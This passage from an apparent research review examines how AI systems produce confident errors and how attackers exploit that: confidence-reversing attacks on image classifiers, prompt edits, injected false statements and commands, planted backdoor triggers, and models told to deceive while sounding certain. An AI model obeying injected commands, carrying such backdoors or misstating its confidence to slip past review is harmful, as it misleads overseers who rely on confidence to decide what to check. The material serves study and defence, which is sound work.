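The two Simhi studies define knowledge as success under a different prompt. One objection is that six right answers in a row show that a model can answer a question in one setting, but perhaps not that it has a stable belief. Simhi and colleagues found that changing the sampling settings or the worked examples usually didn't change their classification. When they removed the examples, agreement with the other versions fell to about 80%.

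Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, accept that what a model knows depends on how it is tested, and they count it as knowing an answer if any attempt brings that answer out. They try paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which adds information, and call an error recoverable if any attempt produces the right answer. More attempts can only move errors into the recoverable group, so the number left over is an upper bound on the errors for which the model cannot produce the right answer. The recoverable and unrecoverable labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

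This is a much weaker test than six out of six. The two main models answered a typical recoverable question correctly on only 13% and 17% of its paraphrases, and some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses. An overseer who didn't know the answer could not find it by majority vote, although the disagreement among the answers would still be a warning. The distinction is still useful because Kim and colleagues found that existing correction methods worked far better on recoverable errors than on the rest.

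*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* avoids relying on a second version of the prompt by examining the probabilities at the moment a model commits to its answer. In instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 16% to 47% of errors occurred when the right answer already had substantial probability, and the share rose with model size. But this is better evidence for hesitation than for certainty misalignment, because if the right answer has a probability of 0.3, the wrong one cannot have more than 0.7.

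*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests models separately on the two facts needed to answer each question. GPT-5.2 got 6% of the questions wrong when it knew both facts, compared with 37% when it knew only one. Stated confidence was not a reliable sign of when a model had failed to combine facts it knew correctly.

A model may also know the right answer but have no internal sign that its current answer is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites the errors Simhi and colleagues found as evidence that such signs are often missing. Yax and colleagues made a similar argument. However, the probes in *HACK* detected some of the errors Simhi and colleagues found.

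Errors on known questions are also a minority of all errors. In the *HACK* tests, Mistral failed all six attempts on 7,650 TriviaQA questions. It knew the answers to 15,493 others and got about 5% of those (roughly 770) wrong under the realistic prompts. The study does not report how many of the 7,650 failures were confident, so the share of confident errors that a model could correct from its own knowledge is unknown.

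If the model could correct an error itself, rewording the question or asking it in a new conversation may be enough. A false belief would remain after both, and correcting it requires outside evidence or further training. Outside evidence may not work either, since the errors that no rewording could fix were also the hardest for Kim and colleagues to correct by giving the models external information.

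## Attacks on the confidence of image classifiers

An attacker can also cause confident errors deliberately, by making small changes to a classifier's input that raise its confidence in wrong answers. Some of these attacks leave every predicted label unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same, but its confidence no longer helps people decide which predictions to check.

### Near certainty about meaningless images

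Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a process modelled on evolution to generate images that a classifier would label with high confidence. Their main target was AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. Many of the generated images were unrecognizable to people, but the network labelled them with more than 99% confidence. Across the categories, its median confidence on the generated images was 88%, about the same as on real photographs.

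The patterns often contained a few features of the category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a few features are enough for a confident classification because a classifier learns only to tell its categories apart. It divides all possible images among those categories, including the vast majority that look like nothing in its training data, so an image can be deep inside the "starfish" region without resembling a starfish.

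Retraining the networks with an added category for fooling images gave mixed results. For a network trained on ImageNet, it cut the median confidence on new fooling images from 88% to 12%. For a network that reads handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, and confidence on new fooling images still reached 99.99%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks must be highly confident on some inputs far from their training data. A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the raw score of every label changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.

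Multiplying almost any input by a growing number α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, the gap between the fastest-growing label score and the others widens steadily. Confidence depends on these gaps, so it approaches 1. With two labels and a gap of 0.2α, for example, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2α)), which is 0.88 when α is 10 and 0.99995 when α is 50. Temperature scaling only delays this. If it halves the scores, α has to reach 100 instead of 50 to produce a confidence of 0.99995.

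The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then cut the values back to the permitted range. Ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images. The researchers also trained networks to have low confidence on noise and on the highest-confidence images they could find near it. This reduced the share to between 0% and 3.4% on three datasets and 50.2% on a fourth, with almost no loss of accuracy. The training helped much less with real photographs of unfamiliar things. One network's average confidence on photographs from categories it had never seen was 76% with or without it.

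### Reversing the ranking without changing a label

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which makes very slight changes to ordinary photographs. The altered photographs are harder to spot than fooling images, which a person would recognise at a glance.

A classifier's *decision boundary* is where two labels tie for the highest probability, so confidence is lowest near it. ACE moves correctly classified images towards the boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified images further away. The table gives an invented example with five predictions.

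| Prediction | Outcome | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Right | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Right | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | Right | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Accuracy is 80% before and after the attack, but the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. An overseer who accepts every answer with confidence above 0.75 and checks the rest would accept only the four right answers before the attack and only the wrong one after it.

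Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the error rate among answers accepted at a given confidence threshold, then averaged it over every possible threshold. If confidence carried no information, this average would equal the model's overall error rate. The table shows the results when no pixel value could change by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. In the "labels only" column, the attacker could see the model's labels but not its workings, and used other networks as stand-ins.

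| Model | Accuracy | No attack | Attacker sees labels only | Attacker knows the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 55.3% |
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 77.6% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 52.3% |
| MobileNetV2 with Monte Carlo dropout | 71.8% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 62.3% |

For EfficientNet, the worst possible ranking of answers by confidence, with every error above every right answer, would score 55.8%. An attacker who knew the model came very close to that score. Almost all of the model's most confident 20% of answers were wrong.

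The last two rows show methods designed to estimate uncertainty better. An ensemble averages several separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The ensemble was somewhat more resistant. When the permitted change was a tenth of the size used in the table, its average error rate rose to 15.5%, compared with 26.9% for a single ResNet50. At the size used in the table, most of that advantage disappeared.

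ACE also worked against SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide which of its own answers to withhold. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one version accepted 64.8% of the images and got only 0.12% of those wrong. At the same acceptance rate, the attack raised the error rate among accepted images to 7.96%. These errors were about 5.2% of all the images, which matches the network's total error rate, so it accepted practically every image it misclassified.

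The attacker has to know which predictions are right, which is a serious limitation. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. An attacker also might not care which predictions are right and only want a lender's model to be confident whenever it approves a loan.

A later paper, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), describes an attack on models that answer questions about images. The attack uses the model's own confidence, without any correct answers, to lower confidence where it was high and raise it where it was low. In all 24 tests, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance. This works because the original confidence was better than chance, so reversing it gives a ranking that is worse than chance. A more informative confidence score therefore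 guides the attack better.

### Raising confidence in every answer

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) compares four attacks that change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. An underconfidence attack lowers confidence in every answer, and an overconfidence attack raises it. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does. A random attack pushes each answer towards an arbitrary confidence, which makes the scores meaningless but less suspicious because they are less extreme.

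The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for two kinds of network, ResNet-50 and the newer Vision Transformer (ViT). The CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 datasets contain photographs of everyday objects and animals, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Before | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
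| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

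The overconfidence attack should worry an overseer most, although it looks almost harmless here. It searches for a small change to the image that brings the probability of the predicted label as close to 1 as possible without changing that label. The attacker doesn't need the true labels, because the attack raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

On CIFAR-100, the attack raised the ResNet's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.996, although nearly 12% of its answers were wrong. Even if every right answer had a confidence of exactly 1, the wrong answers must have averaged at least about 0.97. A reviewer who checked only low-confidence answers would therefore have missed most of the errors. An underconfidence attack instead makes the reviewer waste time checking right answers.

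Monitoring accuracy cannot detect any of these attacks, because they leave the predicted labels unchanged. Monitoring calibration would detect three of the four forms, but it could be misleading about the overconfidence attack, which lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in four of the six rows. The networks in those four rows were underconfident before the attack, so it brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy.

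Raising a classifier's confidence is much harder than lowering it. For CIFAR-100 images on which the ResNet was about 90% confident, lowering its confidence by ten percentage points took a median of about 6 queries to the model, and raising it by ten took 31. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) has since adapted both attacks to networks that classify items by the links between them.

### Detection, recalibration and retraining

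Software that detects tampered images offers some protection, depending on the attacker's access to the model. Obadinma and colleagues tested three existing detectors. When the attacker could only query the model, the detector that was best at catching label-changing attacks (AUROC of at least 0.98) did no better than chance on overconfidence attacks (0.50 to 0.52). When the attacker used full knowledge of the model, the same detector's AUROC was at least 0.94. That figure may be optimistic because, as *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out, detectors that look convincing against a fixed attack often fail once the attacker knows about them.

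Obadinma and colleagues also tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Training on ordinary attacks | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
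| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on untouched images but did not help against the attack. Compression scaling, which the researchers designed to counter the attack, worked best. It moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier with low confidence has probably been attacked. This corrects the average confidence but adds no information about which answers are wrong, so wrong answers whose confidence the attack raised still have high confidence.

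*Adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacked images, has had uneven results. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an EfficientNet trained this way against an attacker who knew the model. When the attacker made tiny changes to the images, the network's average error rate among accepted answers was 14.5%, about half the ordinary network's 29.2%. With changes ten times larger, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network. Emde, Pinto and colleagues found stronger protection in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024). One attack raised an ordinary ImageNet classifier's calibration error from 0.037 to 0.472 without changing any predicted labels. At the same attack strength, the worst result for an adversarially trained classifier was a rise from 0.090 to 0.135, though it was less well calibrated than the ordinary one before the attack. *Robustness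 Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports that training for accuracy under attack can make the ranking by uncertainty worse, and proposes a method that also trains the uncertainty estimate under attack.

### Guarantees against small changes

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against new ones, so some researchers try to prove a limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do. Emde and colleagues build on a technique that averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of an image. A small change to the image can change this average only by a limited amount. The method can therefore guarantee, with high probability, that the label will not change and that the confidence will stay within a known range.

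The worst possible Brier score occurs when every right answer has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong answer has the highest. A right answer with a range of 0.70 to 0.95 then contributes (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09, and a wrong one with a range of 0.40 to 0.80 contributes 0.80² = 0.64. The worst ECE is harder to find because answers can move between bins, so Emde and colleagues approximate it numerically.

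Their limits are loose for all but the smallest changes, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the approximate worst-case calibration error was 0.109 for a change of 0.05 and 0.564 for a change of 1. Training on calibration attacks reduced these figures to 0.100 and 0.471, but on ImageNet the improvement was only one or two percentage points. At the strength that almost completely reversed EfficientNet's ranking, ACE's average change to an ImageNet photograph was about 1 on this scale for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

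The confidence ranges may be more useful to an overseer than the limits on average calibration. An overseer could accept an answer only if the bottom of its range was above the threshold. An attacker could then not push a doubtful image over the threshold with any change small enough for the guarantee to cover, although this rule would also send more correct answers to review. Errors that were already confident before the attack would still pass.

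Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, present a method that needs less computation and works on an existing classifier without retraining. For each confidence bin, they set a limit on calibration error under attack by adding the error on untouched images, a margin for chance, and the most that an attack could shift confidence. They estimate this shift from how steeply confidence changes around each image. On eight medical image datasets, the actual error stayed within the limit in 90% to 99% of bins, compared with less than half for two simpler methods.

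These limits are estimates, not strict guarantees, because the steepness at one point only approximates what happens nearby. They were typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the actual calibration error, which is far too loose to distinguish a bin that is 99% right from one that is 80% right. They covered a total change of only 0.1. On three datasets whose test images differed from the earlier ones, the limits for one network held in as few as 23% of bins.

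None of this protects against a dishonest model owner. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that an owner can choose a network's weights to change its confidence on selected inputs without changing its other outputs. It also demonstrates a practical version that lowers a model's confidence on cases it still labels correctly. An accuracy audit would not detect the change, and the owner could use the artificially low confidence to justify treating those cases differently.

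## False statements and altered prompts given to language models

An attacker can reach a language model through the text it reads, which may come from a user, a web page or another program. Most published attacks on models' confidence have lowered it, which wastes an overseer's time but does not hide errors. However, false facts inserted into prompts and secret triggers planted during training have both made models give wrong answers about as confidently as right ones. When researchers attacked Jev, the model that TypeSafe markets for its calibration, 23.5% of the decisions that still passed a confidence threshold of 0.8 were wrong.

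### Changing the wording of a prompt

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested whether an attacker could shift a model's stated confidence by altering its prompt. The attacker could change the user's question, the worked example that shows the model how to reply, or the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The attacker could see only what the model wrote.

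The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The researchers took 200 questions from each of three datasets: MedMCQA (medicine), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning). They asked the models for their confidence in four ways, ranging from a bare answer with a percentage to an average over several reasoned answers.

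One group of attacks made small edits to the text, such as synonyms and typing errors, and kept the edits that reduced the model's confidence. The attack that replaced, swapped and removed words in the question lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions. The drop averaged 17.6 percentage points on those questions and 7.6 points across all questions. On GPT-4o, the average drop across all questions was 4.8 points.

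Another attack added a string of words to the system prompt, where it affected every question that followed. Obadinma and Zhu found these strings by repeatedly combining and altering the ones that worked best. In the most extreme case, average confidence fell by almost 30 points. But the results were inconsistent, with an average drop of 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5.

These attacks aimed to lower confidence, so they show that stated confidence is fragile, but not that an attacker can make a model confident in a wrong answer. Obadinma and Zhu think attacks that raise confidence are possible but did not test any. They expect such attacks to have less effect because the models' stated confidence is already high most of the time.

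The attacks also changed many answers. Typing errors in the MedMCQA questions changed 62.2% of GPT-3.5's originally correct answers but lowered its confidence on only 18.5% of all questions, so many answers must have changed with no loss of confidence. However, the largest drops in confidence tended to come where the answer changed, which would give an overseer some warning.

Another test suggests that stated confidence depends too little on the question. A useful confidence score should fall sharply when little of the question remains. When the researchers deleted a question's words one by one, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even after most of the words were gone.

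The defences mostly failed. Rewording each prompt before the model read it changed the model's confidence on 34% to 92% of prompts that had not been attacked, depending on the dataset and how the model was asked. Combining answers to several randomly altered copies of the prompt had a similar side effect. Filters for suspicious text usually missed most of the altered prompts.

### Inserting text between the user and the model

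*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who controls software between the user and the model, such as a browser extension. This attacker can add text to the user's question but cannot see or change the answer. The researchers tried adding an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the question's subject, and an unrelated statement.

They tested seven models on questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, using only those that each model answered correctly without an attack. On average, the models then got 55% of these questions wrong with the instruction, 43% with the false statement and 26% with the unrelated one. GPT-4o-mini did worst with the instruction, getting 85.3% wrong, perhaps because its training had made it especially likely to follow instructions.

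Some of these errors might have occurred without an attack. The researchers selected the questions using answers generated with no randomness, but ran the attacks with each model's usual amount. GPT-4o made errors about as often with the false statement (17.2%) as with the unrelated one (17.4%).

The table shows results for four of the models on HotpotQA. The probabilities are averages over the tokens in each answer.

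| Model | Wrong, instruction | Wrong, false statement | Probability, no attack | Probability, instruction | Probability, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 25.1% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 41.1% | 46.3% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.7% | 61.0% | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 51.6% | 68.6% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The instruction clearly reduced confidence in every model, so an overseer who checked low-confidence answers would catch some of the resulting errors. Confidence probably fell because a question has many wrong answers and the instruction favours none of them, so the model spreads probability across them. If so, the drop is a side effect of this particular attack and not a sign that the model has detected an error.

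A false statement gives the model a specific wrong answer to repeat, and confidence hardly changed. In Phi-3.5-mini it rose from 0.87 to 0.91, while the model got more than two thirds of the questions wrong. Even if its remaining right answers all had a probability of 1, its wrong answers must have averaged at least about 0.87, the same as its right answers before the attack. Obadinma and Zhu's attacks were not designed to produce confident errors like these.

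A milder instruction, which asked for an alternative answer without calling for a wrong one, succeeded about 26% of the time. It was harder to notice than the blunt instruction and raised uncertainty less. Llama-2-13B became slightly more confident than it had been without an attack.

Fastowski and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect an attack from three measures of uncertainty in the model's answer. Classifiers that had to recognise one known type of attack had an average AUROC of 0.95 for the instruction, 0.87 for the false statement and 0.89 for the unrelated one. A classifier that had to recognise all three types averaged 0.59. Defenders seldom know which attack to expect, so 0.59 is probably the most realistic figure.

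Even the higher figures may partly reflect the classifiers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the unattacked examples contained only right answers. That ability would still be useful to an overseer, but the test did not include the ordinary errors that a model makes without an attacker. A classifier can also detect unusual combinations of the three measures that a simple confidence threshold would miss because average confidence has barely changed, as with the false statements.

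### False premises in a user's question

Sometimes the false statement comes from the user, who may believe it. In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 questions about health, finance and law that each begin with a false claim presented as common knowledge. They chose confident wording because Sakib and colleagues had earlier found that small open models more often missed false premises when the user sounded sure of them than when the user hedged.

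A response counted as an error if a reader would not learn from it that the premise was false. GPT-5-mini marked the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 90% to 95% of a sample. The table gives each model's error rate, averaged over basic and advanced questions in the three fields. The second and third columns of figures leave out questions on which models gave no usable response, for example because they returned nothing or repeated the prompt.

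| Model | Errors, all questions | Errors, failed questions removed | Worst field and level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 8.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 26.7% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 21.8% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.7% | 14.5% | 31.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 23.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.0% | 25.1% | 45.5% |

Five of the six models failed to correct the claim that the first successful human organ transplant was of a heart (it was of a kidney). GPT-OSS-120B did only slightly better than a model a sixth of its size. The worst-case figures are rough because each comes from only a few dozen questions.

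These error rates probably overstate how often the models gave false answers. In one finance question, the false premise concerned one accounting ratio and the question asked about another. None of the six models corrected the premise, but a model could answer the question well without mentioning it. When Szelestey and colleagues checked longer answers from Qwen3-30B against the web, they found an average of 7.70 correct facts per answer when the prompt included a false premise and 7.65 when it did not.

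The benchmark did not measure the models' confidence, so it cannot show how many of these errors would pass a confidence threshold. It does expose a limit of confidence scores, because a model can be rightly confident in its answer to the question while leaving the user's false belief in place, and the answer's score does not reflect that omission.

### Telling a model to sound certain

ACE, the attack on image classifiers, directly raised confidence in wrong answers. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tried something similar on language models by telling them to give false answers and report the highest confidence they could justify. They asked each model to rate its *belief* (how likely the answer was to be true) and its *commitment* (how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged).

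The instruction raised commitment but not belief. On a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen3-32B's average commitment to its deceptive answers was 0.85 with this instruction and 0.44 with one that only asked it to make the false answer look honest. Its belief was very low in both cases, at 0.05 and 0.07 respectively. The same pattern appeared in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, and average belief changed by at most 0.035.

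An overseer would therefore catch most of these falsehoods by asking how likely an answer is to be true, but might catch fewer by asking how firmly the model stands behind it. Kumaran found that stated confidence often tracks a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness, which suggests that ordinary requests for confidence can elicit a mix of both.

Belief was also the better signal when nobody had asked for a falsehood. Two of the datasets pressured models to mislead, for example by giving them conflicting goals. On these datasets, low belief separated Qwen3-32B's deceptive responses from its other responses with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for low commitment. Readers see how firmly an answer is stated, but not the model's separate estimate of whether it is true. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said they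 would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time.

Further training can have the same effect as an instruction. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which mentioned confidence. The model's commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.10 on both pressure datasets, but its belief barely changed.

### Triggers planted during training

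An attacker who can influence a model's training can also plant a *backdoor* by adding examples that teach the model to behave differently whenever some unusual feature, the *trigger*, appears in the prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with a small model that answers simple factual questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user when the trigger is present. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays the same, so a tester would have to guess the trigger to find the problem.

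Backdoors can target a model's confidence as well as its answers. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, trained four open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with a trigger in half of the training examples. When the trigger was present, the training pushed the models towards equal probabilities for every option, while keeping the original answer slightly ahead. A model that had given its answer a probability of 0.9 might then give it only slightly more than the other options.

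The trigger increased uncertainty on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2% for the fourth. Any increase counted as a success, so the standard was easy to meet. The defences did little on the one model where the researchers tried them. Further training on clean data left the success rate at 100%, removing odd words from the prompt left it at 98%, and switching off a fifth of the model's weights reduced it to 76.8%.

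This attack also lowers confidence, so it mainly makes people distrust right answers. The method could in principle train a model towards any set of probabilities, including near certainty about a wrong answer, but Zeng and colleagues tested only an even spread.

Asad and colleagues provide the closest evidence for the upward direction. They examined models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when a trigger appeared, and kept the six combinations of model and trigger that worked best. In each, the model answered at least 90% of ordinary questions correctly but no more than 60% of triggered ones. These combinations produced 877 false answers.

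With one trigger, the average belief in false answers was 0.84 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-72B. For Qwen2.5-72B, belief, commitment and token probability were all about as good as guessing at distinguishing the triggered false answers from ordinary right ones, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

The attackers trained these models only to give false answers, not to be confident in them, but in some cases high confidence followed. Asad and colleagues suggest that the training altered what the models treat as true, whereas a model instructed to deceive still rates its answer as false. This resembles the difference between a firmly learned falsehood and an error on a question the model can otherwise answer correctly, which can appear even after innocent rewording.

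Ordinary calibration tests would almost certainly miss such a backdoor. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers at 0.99 confidence, and an attacker uses the trigger on 100 of them, all of which are wrong. If 1% of the remaining answers are wrong, the total is 1,099 errors instead of the expected 1,000, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to only 0.001. But the attacker can save the trigger for the decisions where wrong answers do the most harm.

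### Attacking a model trained to be calibrated

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests Jev, a model trained to be calibrated, under attack. Its 862 questions, written or adapted for Jev, cover tasks such as sorting support requests and moderating posts. The attacker usually controlled part of the material Jev had to judge, such as a customer's message, and in some tests could also edit the answer options.

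The researchers used a language model to propose edits to questions, sent the edited questions to Jev, and used Jev's probabilities to guide the next round. They then had language models review the edits and removed those that had changed the correct answer, which left 5,586 altered questions from twelve methods. They counted an attack as successful only if Jev had answered the original question correctly.

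The attacks turned 46.3% of these right decisions into wrong ones, while repeating the original request did so 0.17% of the time. Rewording the text or reordering the options worked at most 9.1% of the time. Adding a plausible but invalid argument for a wrong answer worked 77.2% of the time, compared with 92.0% for planting a direct command. Unlike the command, the argument contained no instruction that a filter might look for.

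Jev's confidence gave partial protection. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the attacks sent 41.3% of the decisions that a service would normally have accepted to human review. Of the decisions it still accepted, 23.5% were wrong. So out of every 100 decisions that Jev would have got right and the service would have accepted, about 41 went to a person, 45 stayed right and 14 became confident errors that the service accepted without review.

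These figures are for a determined attacker who can test many edits on the same model. On a sample of cases, the first edit succeeded 13.1% of the time, compared with 43.2% after a full search. Also, 586 of the reference answers came from Jev itself, which gave them consistently over ten runs. Three other language models agreed with nearly all of these answers, so their source is unlikely to explain much of the result.

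Calibration training may not be what makes Jev vulnerable. Hu and colleagues developed the edits only against Jev, but the altered questions also changed 34.0% to 51.7% of the correct decisions made by eight open models of the same type. They could compare versions of two models with and without an extra stage of reinforcement learning, and the extra stage did not make either model more robust.

No one seems to have run a comparable test of RLCR. Its reward gives little reason to expect much resistance to deliberately misleading arguments, because the training questions contain none.

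Well-calibrated confidence scores might reveal patterns useful for targeted attacks, according to *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), which proposes another calibration-aware training method but leaves this question to future work. The search against Jev used such scores to tell which edits were getting closer to a wrong decision. A service could hide the scores from its users, but this would offer little protection if an attacker can query the same model through a public interface.

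## People deciding which AI answers to check

People may miss an AI's confident error because a review rule sends them only low-confidence answers, or they may see the answer and accept it because the AI seems sure. In experiments that showed people an AI's confidence, participants followed wrong advice more often when the confidence was high. There is much less evidence on whether people also check confident answers less often.

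### Explanations and probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of information that might help people catch an AI's mistakes. In the main experiment, 100 university students solved RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which the solver picks which of eight shapes completes a pattern. The students earned money for each right answer.

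One group of 20 worked without the AI. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with one addition: a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the answer, or the AI's probability for every option. Each participant solved ten puzzles, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

The *error recovery rate* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants replaced with the right one. Rejecting the AI's answer but picking another wrong option doesn't count as a recovery, so the rate depends on people's skill at the puzzles as well as their suspicion of the AI. The students who worked alone got only 24.6% right.

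The table also includes a second experiment, in which 80 other students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| RAVEN | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
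| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the RAVEN puzzles, people corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors when they read a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw its probabilities. Each group faced 80 wrong answers, so they made 13 and 30 corrections respectively. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations make people rely on an AI more without improving their decisions.

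Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in August 2026. In the new version, they report that the differences in recovery across the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), and they conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task. The experiment had only 20 people per group, so it could easily have missed a real difference, but its results do not establish one.

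Another weakness of the comparison is that the two groups saw different models' mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on RAVEN puzzles, produced the probabilities. DCNet's probabilities were uncalibrated and often spread over several options, so participants could often see that its answers were uncertain. The 37.5% is therefore a poor guide to how people handle confident errors.

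The LSAT experiment is closer to that situation, because ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers a very high probability. The AI's explanations led to the most recoveries in this experiment. A reader can check an explanation of a verbal argument against the text of the question, whereas an explanation of a visual puzzle has to put shapes into words. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option, which may have drawn attention to the right one. The paper reports a significant difference in recovery, but it prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake. Even with the best support, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

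Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller RAVEN experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation or heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation or heatmap. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then 3.81.

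Explanations may do harm when the AI is wrong, even if they help otherwise. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. An earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), found that explanations helped no more than displaying the AI's confidence.

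### Performance on similar past cases

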